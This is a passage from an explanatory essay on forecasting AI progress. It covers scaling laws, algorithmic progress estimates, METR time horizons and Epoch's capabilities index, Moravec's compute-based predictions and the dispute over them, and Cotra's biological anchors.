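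In the same discussion, Mark Xu suggested that every method has a range in which more computing power improves it, and that new methods mainly extend the range. Vanessa Kosoy asked whether a chatbot like ELIZA, a 1960s program that replied with stock phrases, could compete with the language model GPT-3 at any scale. It surely couldn't, and in such cases a better method's advantage can't be measured in doublings. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted by Willison (2024), recalled that in about 2011 he would hardly have known what to do with a computer ten times bigger. GPT-3 changed that by showing that one kind of program got better at many practical tasks simply by being larger.

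### Weather, proteins and oil

In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) collected records of computing power and performance in five fields. They fitted a line to each field's data, with computing power on a logarithmic scale.

| Field | Gain from ten times the computing | Gain per doubling | Share of the variation that computing accounts for |
|---|---|---|---|
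| Chess | 242 Elo points | 73 points | 88% |
| Go | 246 Elo points | 74 points | 49% |
| Three-day temperature forecasts | error falls by 0.33°F | 0.10°F | 94% |
| Predicting how proteins fold | 6.7 points out of 100 | 2 points | 87% |
| Finding oil (BP's offshore wells) | success rises by 43 percentage points | 13 points | 85% |

In every field, performance rose by a fixed amount each time computing power was multiplied by a fixed factor. Weather forecasting shows why this can happen. A forecasting program divides the atmosphere into blocks, and halving their size in all three dimensions takes eight times as much computing, so one doubling shortens each side of a block by only about a fifth. Between 1972 and 2017, the average error in the American weather service's three-day forecasts fell from 5.8 to 3.0 degrees, while its computers became vastly faster. As long as computing gets cheaper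 at a steady rate, such gains continue at a steady price. If the price of computing stops falling, each tenfold increase in computing power costs ten times as much as the last.

These figures overstate what computing did by itself, because programs improved during the same years. Rebel gained 274 points from 200 times the computing, or about 120 points per tenfold increase, which is half of what Thompson and colleagues found in the historical record. In their data, a later program usually had both a faster computer and better methods, so the fitted line includes the effect of better methods in the effect of computing. Some of the evidence is also thin. Of about 200 papers on protein folding, only five gave usable figures for computing, and the oil result comes from one company, the only one of four with adequate data.

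The Elo scale is logarithmic, so a gain of 242 points multiplies a player's odds against a given opponent by about four. Chess programs gain the same number of points each time computing power is multiplied by a given factor, which means their odds multiply too. Both descriptions of the improvement are correct, but neither is enough to determine how much better at chess the program has become.

### Predicting the next word

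Language models have their own version of these curves. A language model learns by predicting the next piece of a text, and researchers score its error with a number called the loss. The less probability the model gave to the piece that actually came next, the higher the loss. As training compute grows, the loss falls along a curve known as a scaling law:

loss = floor + constant × compute^(−exponent)

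The floor is the part of the error that no amount of computing removes, since nobody can predict text perfectly. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, used a floor of 1.9 and measured an exponent of 0.093 for a modern design. Suppose a model has a loss of 2.9, which is 1.0 above the floor, and its makers double the training compute:

- 2^(−0.093) ≈ 0.94, so the part above the floor falls from 1.0 to 0.94
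- the total loss falls from 2.9 to 2.84, or about 2 per cent

A loss of 2.9 is equivalent to choosing among 18 equally likely pieces of text, and a loss of 2.84 to choosing among 17. Halving the part of the loss above the floor would take almost 11 doublings, or about 1,700 times the computing. This estimate depends heavily on the exponent. In a well-known 2022 study, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues found an exponent of 0.154 with different data, and at that rate it would take about 90 times the computing.

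Hoffmann's study corrected the best-known early scaling law, which Jared Kaplan and colleagues had published in 2020. Kaplan's group advised developers with more computing power to increase model size much faster than the amount of training text. Hoffmann's group found that the two should grow at the same rate. Later researchers traced part of the earlier error to experiments on models that were too small.

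A lower loss does not translate simply into new abilities. The loss is an average over all kinds of text, so the same small fall could come from better recall of names or from better mathematics. Many tasks also require a long series of correct steps. A model that gets each step wrong 5 per cent of the time completes a 50-step task in 8 per cent of attempts. Halving the error rate raises the completion rate to 28 per cent, and halving the error rate again raises it to 53 per cent. Someone who looked only at finished tasks would see little progress for a long time and then a sudden improvement, even though errors had been falling steadily.

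Both scaling laws describe only the first stage of today's training. Developers now also train models by reinforcement learning, especially on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, and they let the models work through a problem at length before replying. Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2025 estimate that the change to these "reasoning" models improved performance about as much as using ten times the computing in the first stage. However, reasoning models use much more computing each time they answer.

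Returns on this kind of spending can also diminish, as they did for the chess programs. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested six models on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that human contributors needed roughly $2,500 worth of work for each 1 per cent gain in speed. METR let each model spend up to $10,000 per run, and the best two, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, achieved gains of about 1 and 1.5 per cent. METR estimated that a model and a person would achieve equal gains at a budget of $3,300 at most. The model was better value below that budget, and the person was better value above it. These models gained less from each additional dollar, though newer ones may do better.

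### How much comes from better methods?

Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by how much less compute a new method needs to match an old one. A method that reaches the same loss with a tenth of the training compute represents a tenfold gain. In 2024, Anson Ho and colleagues analysed hundreds of language models and estimated a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. They estimated that the compute needed for a given result halved every eight months.

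*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) explains that such estimates are residuals. Researchers estimate how much of the improvement in AI came from growth in training compute and credit the rest to algorithms, much as economists estimate productivity growth. Other improvements, such as better training data, can therefore be counted as algorithmic progress. Gundlach and colleagues also cite Parker Whitfill's argument that Ho's estimate may be about ten times too high, because the more efficient models also tended to be larger.

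Gundlach and colleagues tested the improvements directly by removing later refinements, one at a time, from a small Transformer, the design behind modern language models. They measured how much more computing it needed without each one. Most refinements had saved less than half of the computing. Together, all the changes they tested, including the move to the Transformer from an older design called the LSTM, reduced the computing needed by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7, so the improvements overlapped. Including published estimates for changes they had not tested raised the total to about 76, far below 22,000.

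They found most of the missing progress when they trained models of different sizes. The Transformer needed about 8 times less computing than the LSTM to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times less to reach a lower one. They calculated that the advantage would be about 350 times for a training run of about 10^22 FLOPs, the budget they took from the trend among notable models up to 2023. The corrected balance between model size and data, and some smaller gains, brought the total to 3,360 times. Measured logarithmically, 88 per cent of that total came from the Transformer and the corrected balance, the two changes whose value grows with scale.

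This is a long extrapolation, since the largest models they trained had only 29 million adjustable settings. Small changes in the measured exponents would change the total considerably. It is more certain that a better method helps more when people have more computing power to use it with, because something similar happened in chess.

There may be no single rate of algorithmic progress. For someone training models with only 10^16 FLOPs, Gundlach and colleagues estimate a gain of perhaps 20 times in a decade, less than the 32 times that hardware would provide if it doubled every two years. The rate also depends on which model is used as the baseline. In one of their examples, a series of ever larger Transformers improves by 63 per cent a year compared with the LSTM, but doesn't improve after an initial twofold gain when compared with an ordinary Transformer.

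Many forecasters multiply computing power by the gain from algorithms and call the result effective compute. This is accurate only if a better algorithm gives the same advantage at every scale. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) describes the alternative, in which better algorithms raise the exponent of the scaling law, so their advantage grows with the amount of computing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* considers an extreme case in which better algorithms help only if developers have enough training compute to use them. Even a sudden leap in algorithms would then have a limited effect until developers had that compute. The more closely AI resembles this case, the less sense it makes to credit separate shares of progress to hardware and software.

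### Time horizons

Loss and Elo points are hard to relate to human work. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced a measure that uses human time instead, the 50 per cent time horizon. METR first has skilled people do a set of tasks and records how long they take. AI models then attempt the same tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For each model METR fits a curve of the form

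log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = a − b × log2(t)

where p is the model's chance of success, t is the time a person needs, and a and b are numbers chosen to fit the results. The time horizon is the value of t at which p is one half, which works out as 2^(a/b). A time horizon of two hours means that the model should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a person two hours. The model itself usually finishes much sooner.

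*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) puts the time horizon of GPT-3.5, the first model behind ChatGPT, at about 30 seconds. GPT-4 reached 4 minutes in 2023, GPT-5 about 3 hours in August 2025 and Claude Opus 4.6 about 12 hours in February 2026. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), time horizons have doubled about every 196 days since 2019, but about every 131 days since 2023.

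Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the training compute of notable models grew by a factor of 4.1 a year, doubling about every six months. If that rate held after 2023, the time horizon has grown by a factor of roughly 2.6 for each doubling of training compute. The extra computing wasn't the only cause, because developers also improved their methods and data in those years and used more computing for each answer.

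Part of the recent speed may be temporary. *METR Time Horizons* predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, when reinforcement learning accounts for a sizeable share of spending on computing. Developers could increase that share quickly while it was small, but it can't exceed the whole budget.

Doubling the time horizon doesn't always represent the same improvement. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. They found that tasks which take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks which take 30 minutes. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. They don't dispute that time horizons have grown exponentially.

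The time a task takes people is also only a rough guide to how hard it is for a model. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

By early 2026 the best models were solving some of the hardest tasks in the set. METR's uncertainty range for Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours, and in May METR warned that it couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes the much longer and more open-ended tasks that METR added in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still growing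 exponentially, but models did worse when the work required judgment. They were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, and when METR asked them to design new tests for AI, its staff found none of the designs useful.

Critics have long argued that METR's usual tasks are too tidy. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin notes that all of them can be scored automatically, that none involves working with others, and that mistakes rarely have serious consequences. He also thinks the group of people who set the human times was too small and unrepresentative. METR acknowledges that real work is messier than its tasks, and that its times come from people who are new to a project and therefore slower than those who know it. METR has found similar exponential growth in other fields, but from very different starting levels.

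Results from real research support the critics' view of AI's level of ability. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports how often AI agents completed the company's own research tasks without help. Between March and October 2026, their estimated success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents succeeded far more often at monitoring training runs (79 per cent) than at writing the code that runs finished models (25 per cent).

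Fitting METR's kind of curve to these figures gives a time horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October. Both are far below the 12 hours METR had measured for Opus 4.6 in February. The growth rate is closer to METR's, with the horizon doubling about every five months, but these estimates are rough because each month's curve is fitted to only two points. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses a stricter standard, the length of task that OpenAI's agents complete 80 per cent of the time. He finds that this length grew much more slowly from June to October than forecasts based on METR's chart predicted.

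### Combining many tests

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines results from many tests by estimating how difficult each test is and how capable each model is. This makes two models' scores comparable even if they didn't take all the same tests. Nguyen and Fithian point out that the index is broader than the time horizon, but its units are harder to interpret. Ten more hours of time horizon means a model can do longer tasks, but nobody can say as concretely what ten more points on the index would let it do.

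In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, capability rises in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute:

capability = k × log(compute) + b

On the index, each doubling adds the same number of points, as Thompson and colleagues found for chess and weather forecasts. The paper's main estimate treats better algorithms as a rise in b, which adds the same number of points to small and large models. If better algorithms also raise k, large models gain more than small ones, a pattern similar to the one Gundlach and colleagues found.

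The index has also shown AI progress speeding up without a matching change in computing. METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, reports that METR concluded Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast by October 2026 as a year earlier, with a possible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic was using more computing, but METR ruled that out as the cause. METR's best guess was that about 80 per cent of the acceleration came from Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, though the public version of its report omits most of the evidence for that figure. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adds that scores for unreleased models made the acceleration clearer, because the public models' scores alone could have been mistaken for a single jump.

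Computing still matters in this case, because AI systems that do research run on it. At OpenAI, the median researcher's daily use of AI agents in October would have cost $2,400 at the prices customers pay. A company can now use its computers to train larger models, to let models think longer or to research better methods. How much AI improves when computing power doubles depends on how the company divides it among these uses.

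The time horizon and the index both measure performance on tasks that someone chose. If one number predicts a model's results on many different tests, that is some evidence of a general ability. But neither measure accounts for how much practice the model needed, which is central to Chollet's definition of intelligence. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, adds that no measure of AI has units of constant size like degrees Celsius. Researchers can usually tell which of two models is better, but "twice as capable" has no definite meaning until they specify the task and how it is scored.

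## What was doubling, and what dates did Moravec draw from it?

Moravec used computing power per dollar, measured in MIPS per $1,000, to predict when capable machines would arrive. In his 1998 paper, he plotted this figure from 1900, when the machines were mechanical calculators. The figure rose about a thousandfold between 1900 and 1940 and a millionfold between 1940 and 1980. A thousandfold increase is about ten doublings and a millionfold about twenty, so the doubling time fell from four years to two. By his account, it shortened to 18 months in the 1980s and 12 months in the late 1990s.

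On a logarithmic chart the curve therefore bent upwards, and Moravec took this as a hint that the doubling time would keep shrinking. He attributed the faster doubling to competition. Companies that wanted to grow tried to beat the industry's usual pace, and the time needed to release a new generation of computers fell from two years to under nine months during the 1980s.

He also answered engineers who expected physical limits to stop the trend. In the mid-1970s, when the finest details on a chip measured about 3 micrometres, many engineers had warned of overheating, stray currents and faulty memory cells, but the industry solved all these problems. In 1996 similar warnings appeared about details of 0.1 micrometres. Moravec expected new components that use quantum effects to take over in time, perhaps making progress even faster. However, yearly doubling was only a few years old when he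 wrote, which is a short record for predicting thirty more years.

### Other quantities that double

Moore's law concerns the number of transistors on a chip, though people often use the name for any growth in computing. Epoch AI gives the doubling time for transistor counts as two years. Until the mid-2000s, smaller transistors also let a chip run at a higher clock speed without getting hotter. When that stopped, manufacturers used the extra transistors mainly for more processor cores, which help only with work that a program can divide among them. As a result, a chip with twice as many transistors may run some programs hardly any faster.

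The power of the fastest supercomputers grows at a different rate, because their owners can buy more hardware as well as better hardware. By Moravec's figures, top supercomputers went from a billion calculations a second in 1990 to a trillion by about 1998, doubling roughly every ten months.

Training compute has grown faster than any of these. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that it grows by a factor of five each year for leading language models. Training compute is a total number of operations, so a company can raise it by running the same chips for longer. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the combined computing power of all the AI chips sold in a quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 each year since 2024, after a surge in 2023.

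The closest modern equivalent of Moravec's quantity is the performance of AI chips per dollar. Epoch AI averaged this over the chips customers bought from 2023 to 2025 and found that it grew by about 49 per cent a year after inflation.

| Quantity | Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| MIPS per $1,000 | 1940 to 1980 | 2 years |
| MIPS per $1,000 | 1980s | 18 months |
| MIPS per $1,000 | late 1990s | 12 months |
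| Transistors on a chip (Moore's law) | usual figure | 2 years |
| Speed of the top supercomputers | 1990 to about 1998 | about 10 months |
| AI chip performance per dollar | 2023 to 2025 | 1.7 years |
| Computing power of AI chips sold per quarter | since 2024 | 9 months |
| Training compute of leading language models | since 2020 | 5.2 months |

Fivefold annual growth in training compute is about 2.3 doublings a year, while the 49 per cent from cheaper chips is about 0.6 of a doubling. Cheaper chips therefore explain only about a quarter of the growth. Most of the rest must come from companies buying more chips and running them for longer. A forecast based on price leaves out this growth in spending, while one based on training compute depends on companies being able to keep spending more.

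How much computing power a dollar buys depends on which costs are counted. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) divides a chip's speed by its purchase price in 2024 dollars, leaving out electricity, cooling and buildings. Those costs matter little for a single home computer but a great deal for a data centre.

### Turning a doubling time into a date

If the doubling time stays the same, the date follows from a short formula:

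date = start + doubling time × log2(computing needed ÷ computing available)

The number of doublings needed to close a gap in computing power is the base-2 logarithm of the gap. A millionfold gap takes about 20 doublings. If matching the brain takes a thousand times more computing than the forecaster thought, the gap becomes a billionfold and takes about 10 more doublings.

| Gap | Doublings | At 12 months | At 18 months | At 24 months |
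|---|---|---|---|---|
| A million | 20 | 20 years | 30 years | 40 years |
| A billion | 30 | 30 years | 45 years | 60 years |

A thousandfold error in the estimate of the brain's computing power moves the date by 10 years if computing power doubles every year, and by 20 if it doubles every two years. If computers must become a million times more powerful to match the brain, assuming that their power doubles every year when it actually doubles every two also moves the date by 20 years. With yearly doubling, the estimate of the brain's power would have to be wrong by a factor of a million to move the date that far.

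Moravec could therefore tolerate a rough estimate from the retina. Carlsmith's main range for the brain, from 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, spans about 13 doublings. Computing power would take 13 years to grow that much at the pace of the late 1990s, or 27 years at the pace of the decades after the war. That is a lot of uncertainty, but much less than a ten-thousand-fold range suggests.

The date Moravec gave in 1998 is also sensitive to the doubling time. He estimated that $1,000 bought 1 MIPS in 1990. Reaching 100 million MIPS for the same price would take 26.6 doublings, which means 2017 if power doubles every year and 2030 if it doubles every 18 months. Moravec wrote that cheap machines would have the necessary power in the 2020s, so he seems to have allowed for slower growth than the yearly doubling he reported.

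### The forecasts in order

Some of Moravec's dates are for hardware and others are for what machines will be able to do.

| Forecast made in | What he dated | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 1976 | 1 million MIPS for $1 million | about 1986 |
| 1988 | 10 million MIPS for $10 million | before 2010 |
| 1988 | 10 million MIPS for $1,000 | by 2030 |
| 1988 | Machines equal to people | about 2028 |
| 1988 | Robots with human intelligence in common use | by 2038 |
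| 1998 | 100 million MIPS in a cheap machine | 2020s |
| 1998 | Machines matching people even at movement and social interaction | by about 2048 |
| 1999 | General-purpose mobile robots as big as people | by 2010 |
| 2003 | Personal computers with the power of a human brain | 2023 to 2033 |
| 2003 | Robots with human-scale intelligence | before 2050 |

Moravec's 1976 forecast started from the price of transistors. He found that the price of a given electronic function had fallen tenfold every five years, counting gains in speed and reliability. He expected a hundredfold fall over the next five years, because microprocessors were about to go into washing machines, televisions and cars, and then the usual tenfold fall over the five years after that. He thought a machine somewhat weaker than the PDP-10 could already be built for $1,000, so a million of them would cost $1 billion. After the expected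 thousandfold fall, the same computing power would cost $1 million.

In his 2004 recollection, Moravec described the plan as a project on the scale of the Apollo Moon landings, costing a few billion dollars over about ten years. The two versions are consistent if the project bought much of its hardware before prices had fallen. By the end of the 1970s he saw that nobody would pay for it. He then estimated that a supercomputer with the necessary power would take about 20 years, if AI received the kind of effort that went into the weapons laboratories' machines.

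Between the 1976 essay and the late 1990s, the date for the hardware moved from about 1986 to about 2030. Assuming 18 months per doubling, the 44 years divide up as follows:

- 15 years because he now wanted the machine to cost $1,000 instead of $1 million
- 14 years because, by his later figures, $1,000 did not buy 1 MIPS until 1990
- 10 years because his estimate for the brain had risen from 1 trillion operations a second to 100 trillion
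- 5 years because he had counted on a thousandfold fall in price over ten years, where an 18-month doubling time gives a hundredfold fall

So Moravec's changes of mind about the brain account for less than a quarter of the delay. The 14 years are the most surprising item. His 1976 price was for processor boards and memory bought in bulk, and a finished, usable computer cost much more. At $1,000 per MIPS, a million dollars in 1990 bought a thousandth of the computing power he had expected it to buy in 1986.

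Moravec's later forecasts changed less. In 1991 he expected computing power to grow a thousandfold in ten years, or double every year. In the 1990s he raised his estimate of the brain's computing power tenfold, but his date for a $1,000 machine to match it stayed at about 2030 because computing had been getting cheaper faster than he had assumed in 1988.

### Did he predict AI by 2010?

In 2021, a dispute arose over Moravec's 1988 forecasts. Yudkowsky's essay on forecasts from biology opens with an invented dialogue in which Moravec presents *Mind Children* and predicts strong AI "in 2010 or thereabouts". Yudkowsky used this as an early example of a method he thinks never works. If Moravec did predict this, he was wrong.

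In the comments on Yudkowsky's essay, Christiano called this uncharitable and probably a misreading. He quoted the sentence he took to be its source, in which Moravec puts the speed needed to match a person at ten trillion operations a second. Moravec says that if progress kept its pace, a $10 million supercomputer would reach that speed before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer would reach it by 2030. Christiano read the book as forecasting AI somewhere between those dates, with wide margins.

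The formula accounts for the gap between the two dates. One machine costs 10,000 times as much as the other, which is 13.3 doublings, or 20 years at 18 months each. Both dates are for the hardware, not for when somebody will have written the program.

Daniel Kokotajlo, another commenter, went back to *Mind Children* (Moravec, 1988) and found a section headed "Human equivalence in 40 years", which points to 2028. He took "human equivalence" to mean computing power on a personal computer. He also found a passage about robots that would work alongside people in half a century, with far better reasoning than ours and roughly equal perception and movement. The publisher's description distinguishes less clearly between hardware and ability, and says Moravec expected machines to reach human equivalence within forty years.

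The writer Gwern also defended Moravec, but he cited the forecast of cheap hardware in the 2020s, which comes from the 1998 paper. Yudkowsky replied that the paper came ten years after the book, and that Moravec might have revised a bad forecast after watching it begin to fail. That is a fair reply to Gwern, but it doesn't answer Christiano, who quoted the book.

Moravec's 2004 recollection also counts against Yudkowsky. He recalled predicting ten trillion operations a second in a $10,000 computer by about 2020 or 2030. The price differs from the book's, but the trend is the same, since a machine that costs $1,000 in 2030 would cost $10,000 about five years earlier, in the middle of the range he remembered.

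Yudkowsky therefore treated Moravec's date for a supercomputer as a prediction of when machines would match human minds. The book's dates for machines as able as people are about 2028 and 2038, which are also later than most of the range Christiano suggested. Yudkowsky could still argue that Moravec should have predicted AI for 2010, because if computing power is what AI lacks, the largest computer should be enough to demonstrate it. In the same discussion, Vanessa Kosoy made the related point that computers had passed Moravec's threshold years before and human-level AI had not followed. Both points are objections to Moravec's theory rather than evidence of what he predicted. Moravec's answer was that supercomputers cost too much to use in place of people.

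### Evolution as a timetable

In 2003 Moravec added a second estimate that needs no doubling time. Moravec noted that the first multicelled animals with nervous systems appeared about 550 million years ago, and animals with brains as capable as a guppy's perhaps 200 million years later. He judged that robots had covered similar ground in about 20 years. The rest is division:

- 200 million years ÷ 20 years = 10 million years of evolution for each year of robotics
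- the remaining 350 million years ÷ 10 million = 35 years, which leads to 2038

This assumes that whatever took evolution a long time will also take engineers a long time. It agrees well with his other dates, but it isn't independent of them, because he matched the robots of 2003 with guppies by comparing the robots' computers with the retina.

The result also depends on when robotics began. Grey Walter built his electronic tortoises around 1950. If we count from then, robots took about 53 years to reach the guppy's level, so each year of robotics covered fewer than 4 million years of evolution, and the remaining 350 million years would take until the 2090s.

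The assumption that evolution took longer to produce harder abilities looks worse when applied to people. Moravec thought abstract reasoning was perhaps less than 100,000 years old. If engineers work ten million times faster than evolution, they would need less than four days to add it to a robot that already had everything else. He believed reasoning was easy compared with seeing and moving, but not easy enough to add in four days. Reasoning wasn't a goal of evolution, so how long it took to appear may depend more on which animals needed it than on how hard it is to build.

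### What $1,000 buys

Moravec's first hardware forecast failed, but the supercomputer he predicted in 1988 arrived early. He had expected it by 2010, at a cost of $10 million. In 2004 Virginia Tech connected 1,100 Macintosh computers, each with two processors, for about $6 million. Moravec reported that the cluster ran at over 10 trillion operations a second in tests.

By Carlsmith's figures, a chip that cost about $10,000 in 2020 could do 10^14 FLOP/s, or 10^13 for each $1,000. *Mind Children* had predicted that speed for a $1,000 machine in 2030, so by this measure the predicted date was ten years too late. Gwern (2026), in *30 Questions for Hans Moravec*, calls the forecast "remarkably accurate".

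Moravec put an ordinary personal computer at 1,000 MIPS in 2003. Reaching 10 million MIPS for $1,000 in 2020 took 13.3 doublings in 17 years, or one every 15 months. This does not show that computing kept doubling at the old pace, because it compares a general-purpose computer with a chip that does the same arithmetic on many numbers at once. Without that change of machine, progress was slower. Epoch AI lists two earlier estimates for FLOP/s per dollar, with doubling times of 2.3 and 4.4 years. The quantum components that Moravec expected to speed up progress never replaced ordinary transistors.

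Moravec's higher target from 1998 was 100 trillion instructions a second. Each of these growth rates gives a different answer for 2026 when applied to Carlsmith's figure for 2020.

| Doubling time after 2020 | Operations a second for $1,000 in 2026 | Year $1,000 buys 100 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 years | 115 trillion | about 2026 |
| 2.3 years | 60 trillion | about 2028 |
| 4.4 years | 26 trillion | about 2035 |

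The fastest of these rates comes from recent sales of AI chips, and the other two come from older studies. American prices have roughly doubled since 1998, so Moravec's $1,000 is worth about $2,000 today, which buys twice as much computing power and so adds one more doubling. With this adjustment for inflation, computers reach the target around 2030 even at the slowest rate.

The kind of arithmetic makes a larger difference. The robot computer Jetson Thor is about 65 times as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 32-bit ones, a gap of six doublings, or about ten years at the current pace. These prices cover only the chip, but Moravec also wanted 100 million megabytes of memory, far more than $1,000 buys.

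With those reservations, Moravec's 1998 hardware forecast was about right. $1,000 now buys a few tens of trillions to a hundred trillion simple operations a second, which is close to what he predicted for this decade. Few technology forecasts do as well after 28 years. He was partly lucky, because the growth rate he relied on did not last and a different kind of chip made up for most of the shortfall.

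### What the machines can do

Moravec's dates for abilities have a poorer record so far. Machines did not equal people in the 1980s. In *Rise of the Robots*, Moravec expected general-purpose mobile robots the size of people by 2010, and in 2003 he moved the date for robots that do simple chores to 2020. Both dates have passed without such robots. It is too early to judge his forecasts for 2028, 2038 and 2050.

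Infobae's *En 1988 anticipó inteligencia artificial de nivel humano en 2028* (July 2026) reported on a profile of Moravec by Dan Kagan-Kans in *New York* magazine. Asked whether his 1988 prediction still held, Moravec said it was more or less on track. That is plausible for reasoning, since AI already outperforms most people in some fields. But the robot he described in 1988 was also supposed to see and move about as well as a person, and no robot is close to that in an unfamiliar house.

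Moravec had not expected this progress to come from neural networks. In the 1980s Geoffrey Hinton was working on them a few metres from his office at Carnegie Mellon, but Moravec thought they were a dead end. He expected advanced AI to consist of modules that engineers had designed by hand, each for a particular ability. According to Infobae, Kagan-Kans judged Moravec's calculation crude, because computing power grew at uneven rates and the figure for the brain was doubtful, but considered his emphasis on computing brilliant.

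Being wrong about the method does only limited damage to Moravec's case. He had argued since 1976 that powerful computers would let people find good programs by experiment, and researchers did find out by experiment how well large neural networks work. The mistake does weaken his dates, because a hardware trend can't be used to predict how long those experiments will take, and Moravec never had a way to calculate it. His 2003 article put brain-like computing power in personal computers between 2023 and 2033 and human-scale robots before 2050, which leaves up to 27 years for developing the programs. Gwern argued in 2021 that Moravec treated cheap computing as a condition for starting the research, not as a guarantee of quick success. If so, the forecasts are more reasonable but also harder to prove wrong, because whenever a fast enough machine shows little ability, one can say that the right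 program hasn't been found yet.

The most capable AI systems weren't trained on $1,000 computers. Epoch AI estimates that training the language model Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOPs), and its key findings list this as the largest known training run. A machine doing 100 trillion operations a second would need about 160,000 years to do that many. Moravec imagined training robots on factory computers a thousand times as powerful as the robots' own, but even those would need about 160 years.

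Moravec's dates don't account for spending on this scale, because he compared the price of a computer with the wages of the one person it might replace. A company can copy a trained program for millions of customers and divide the cost of training among them. Moravec relied on such copying when he proposed large factory computers for training, but he still expected humanlike machines to arrive when the computer needed to run each one would cost about $1,000.

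## Have later forecasts based on the brain done better?

Moravec asked when a $1,000 computer would be fast enough to run a mind. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, later asked when someone could afford to train one. Her study, Cotra (2020), *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, became the best-known forecast of its kind since Moravec's. TAI stands for transformative AI, which she defined in an interview, AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), as software that makes economic growth ten times faster. The economy would then grow about 32 per cent a year, doubling every two and a half years instead of every 25.

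Cotra's forecast has four inputs, of which only the first comes from biology: the training compute that transformative AI would need with the methods of 2020, the rate at which better algorithms reduce that amount, the rate at which computing gets cheaper, and the money companies will spend on a single training run. The forecast date is the year in which the largest affordable run meets the compute requirement.

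She began with Carlsmith's central figure for the brain, 10^15 FLOP/s, and raised it to 10^16 because AI programs seemed to use computing less efficiently than brains do. Part of the evidence was a comparison like Moravec's. According to a summary by the blogger Scott Alexander (Astral Codex Ten, 2022), she noted that DeepMind's program for the game StarCraft had about as much computing power as a honeybee and seemed about equally impressive. Alexander questioned what ability the two could be compared on.

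A Japanese supercomputer could already do 10^17 FLOP/s in 2020, ten times what Cotra thought a transformative model would need to run, but it was far too slow to train one in a reasonable time.

### What training a mind might take

Cotra gave most weight to estimates based on neural networks. She calculated their training compute as

training compute = F × H × K × P^α

F is the amount of computation the model uses for each second of humanlike work, 10^16 FLOPs. P is its number of parameters, the settings that training adjusts. K × P^α is the number of examples needed to train that many parameters, with K and α taken from experiments on existing networks. H is the effective horizon, the amount of work a model must do before its trainers can tell whether a change made it better or worse.

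To estimate P, she assumed that a network does 1 to 100 FLOPs per parameter for each output, and that 0.1 to 10 outputs a second would match human speed. People speak about 2.5 words a second and take about a quarter of a second to react. These ranges give 10^13 to 10^17 parameters. She centred her estimate on 3 × 10^14, slightly fewer than the brain's synapses.

In Alexander's simplified version, the training compute is about H × 10^30 FLOPs. With H in seconds, this implies about 10^14 examples, and the horizon then makes an enormous difference:

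- 1 second: 10^30 FLOPs
- 1 hour: 4 × 10^33 FLOPs
- 1 year: 3 × 10^37 FLOPs

Cotra called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty. She thought models trained with short horizons could do a lot of useful work. A program can learn to answer customers' calls largely by predicting the next few words, because the right reply rarely depends on how the whole call will end. But transformative AI might need abilities that evolution shaped through outcomes years away, such as whether an animal lived to raise its young. Training those abilities directly might require equally long trials.

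She also considered three anchors that don't depend on a choice of horizon in this way. The lifetime anchor counts the computation one brain does while growing up. The evolution anchor counts the computation of all the nervous systems that have ever existed:

10^16 seconds × 10^20 animals × 10^5 FLOP/s per animal = 10^41 FLOPs

This treats every animal as a tiny worm, because worms are so numerous that larger animals hardly change the total.

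The genome anchor keeps the brain's computing speed but gives the model only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 7.5 × 10^8. The rationale is that evolution selected among compact genomes that grow into large brains, a much smaller search than one among all possible brains. Alexander objected that a Japanese canopy plant has a genome fifty times larger than ours. The method would also have to grow each candidate genome into a brain before testing it, which current training does not do.

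| Anchor | FLOPs, using 2020 methods | Cotra's weight |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10^24 before adjustment | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10^30 | 20% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 10^33 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10^36 | 15% |
| Genome | 10^33 | 10% |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% |

The FLOP figures are Alexander's rounded ones. Cotra's own medians for the neural networks run from about 10^31 to 10^38. The weights add up to 90 per cent, which leaves some probability that none of these amounts would be enough.

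### From a training bill to a date

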